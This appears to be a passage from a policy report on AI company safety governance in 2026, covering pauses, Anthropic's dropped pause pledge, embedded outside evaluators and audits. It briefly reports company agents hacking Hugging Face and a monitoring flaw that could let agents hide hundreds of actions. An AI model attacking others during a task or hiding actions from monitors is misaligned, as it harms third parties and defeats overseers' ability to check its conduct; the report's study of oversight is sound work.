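The prospect of regulation is harder to assess. Federal regulation seemed unlikely in September because Donald Trump rejected a slowdown. It was more likely by the time of Anthropic's delay because Democrats had won both chambers of Congress. Amodei presented the company's actions as a demonstration of the laws he wanted, so he may have hoped to shape regulation more than to avoid it.

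Incidents explain more of these decisions than anything else, which fits the view that companies yield to visible crises. But publicity may have mattered less than what managers learned from the incidents. Managers who discovered that their own agents had attacked another company may have been frightened, and might have paused even if no journalist had found out.

### The pause pledge that Anthropic dropped

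Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* used to contain a promise to pause development if the company's safeguards were inadequate. Anthropic removed the promise in February 2026, five months before the break-in at Hugging Face. Under the new version, the company would not pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Semafor reported that the aim was to avoid slowing development, which fits the view that pressure favours release.

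Anthropic had weakened the policy before. In 2023 it promised to define the safeguards for its fourth level of risk before it reached the third. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reports that in May 2025 the company released Claude Opus 4 with third-level protections, but without having done everything it had originally promised for the fourth. Anthropic replied that it had revised the policy in October 2024 and that the 2023 version was outdated.

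Both companies had paused some work by August, so Transformer's headline on the February change, "The end of voluntary pauses", turned out to be wrong. But the pauses now depend on what executives think at the time. Amodei can extend or end Anthropic's delay in January, and outsiders have no written promise to hold him to.

Judging by the public evidence, the pauses did not keep either company from releasing a new flagship for long. Between August and early December, OpenAI released Astra and GPT-6.2, and Anthropic released Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5.5. The pauses may still have made these models safer, because the companies used some of the time to improve their monitoring.

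### Whether the promised evaluators have started work

An embedded evaluator works inside an AI company but belongs to another organisation. The evaluator is meant to see roughly what an employee sees and tell the public whether the company keeps its promises. Regulators already station examiners inside the largest banks in a similar way.

METR's team has started work at Anthropic. By 15 October, its six members had company laptops, office space and access to internal systems, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Anthropic cannot veto what the team publishes about the company's risks, incidents and practices. It can remove certain kinds of information, but METR may say publicly whether it thinks the removals were justified. Other evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological threats, needs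 Anthropic's approval to publish.

OpenAI had tried a smaller version in the summer. From 21 July to 11 August, METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to examine OpenAI's monitoring system. They found a flaw that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*. OpenAI said it had patched the flaws that affected its production safeguards, but the researchers had not verified this. The company received a 61-page report, but only a broad summary was made public.

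On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with four evaluators: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The terms differ.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size or length | Six people | Six people for four months | Six weeks |
| Subject | Risks, incidents and safety practices | Whether models undermine human control | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests |
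| Main limits | No customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture | OpenAI may withhold information and chooses which staff they meet | OpenAI approves models, documents and researchers in advance |

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says that its team may publicly explain the limits on its work. If the work began when Apollo announced the agreement, it will finish in mid-March 2027. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* promises public findings. Both organisations described future work, so it is unclear how much they had done by early December.

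Altman had promised evaluators the same access as employees. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the programme much more restrictive than that. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objected to OpenAI's control over what the evaluators could see and whom they could meet. Mowshowitz was more positive in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praising the choice of organisations but agreeing that the company had not kept Altman's promise.

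A company can limit an investigation to the less embarrassing questions. After the break-in, OpenAI asked METR and Redwood to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). The warnings that OpenAI had missed in May fell outside that period, and the public learned about them from the company itself.

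### What investors, courts and staff could learn

Investors currently have to rely on a company's own account of why it delayed a model and whether it used the time well. METR could, for example, report whether Anthropic's security had improved enough by January to justify starting the next model. Shareholders would still lack the votes to stop it, but they could ask more precise questions.

An independent report would help courts because negligence depends partly on what a company knew and what precautions were reasonable. If evaluators had warned about a fault before it caused an injury, the victim's lawyers would not have to search the company's files for the warning. This also gives companies a reason to keep evaluations narrow, so Ramakrishnan's worry that liability discourages companies from looking for risks applies here too.

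Staff might gain a lawful way to discuss their doubts with someone outside the company. This works better at Anthropic, which has told employees what they may share with METR, than at OpenAI, where managers choose some of the conversations. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that Tomek Korbak, one of the researchers OpenAI dismissed in October, says the company told him it dismissed him over how he had communicated with METR.

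All these arrangements are voluntary, and a company could decline to renew one after a damaging report. Illinois has passed a law that will require audits from 2028. Regular mandatory audits would let investors and courts compare one year with another, and would give staff reason to expect that someone will check their managers' claims. But an audit usually covers a past period, so it may be less useful than an evaluator who is on site when a test goes wrong. The requirement is also more than a year away, a long wait given that OpenAI released two major models between September and December 2026.

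Amodei wants federal law to go further by requiring testing and letting the authorities block dangerous models. He also thinks companies should remain liable for harm they carelessly cause, even if they comply with the rules. Mowshowitz supports these ideas but doubts that audits would have "teeth", because a company could satisfy the letter of a requirement without revealing much. Other critics want a ban. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) quotes Representative Greg Casar, who, with Senator Bernie Sanders, has proposed banning AI "too powerful for humans to control".

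Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI agreed to internal controls, outside auditors and a board committee on safety in the White House accord of 29 September. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but nobody can sue a company merely for breaking it. It may still have had some effect, since OpenAI cited it when announcing its four evaluators, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. A company that falsely told customers or shareholders it was complying might also face a deception claim, the kind state governments have already brought over ChatGPT.
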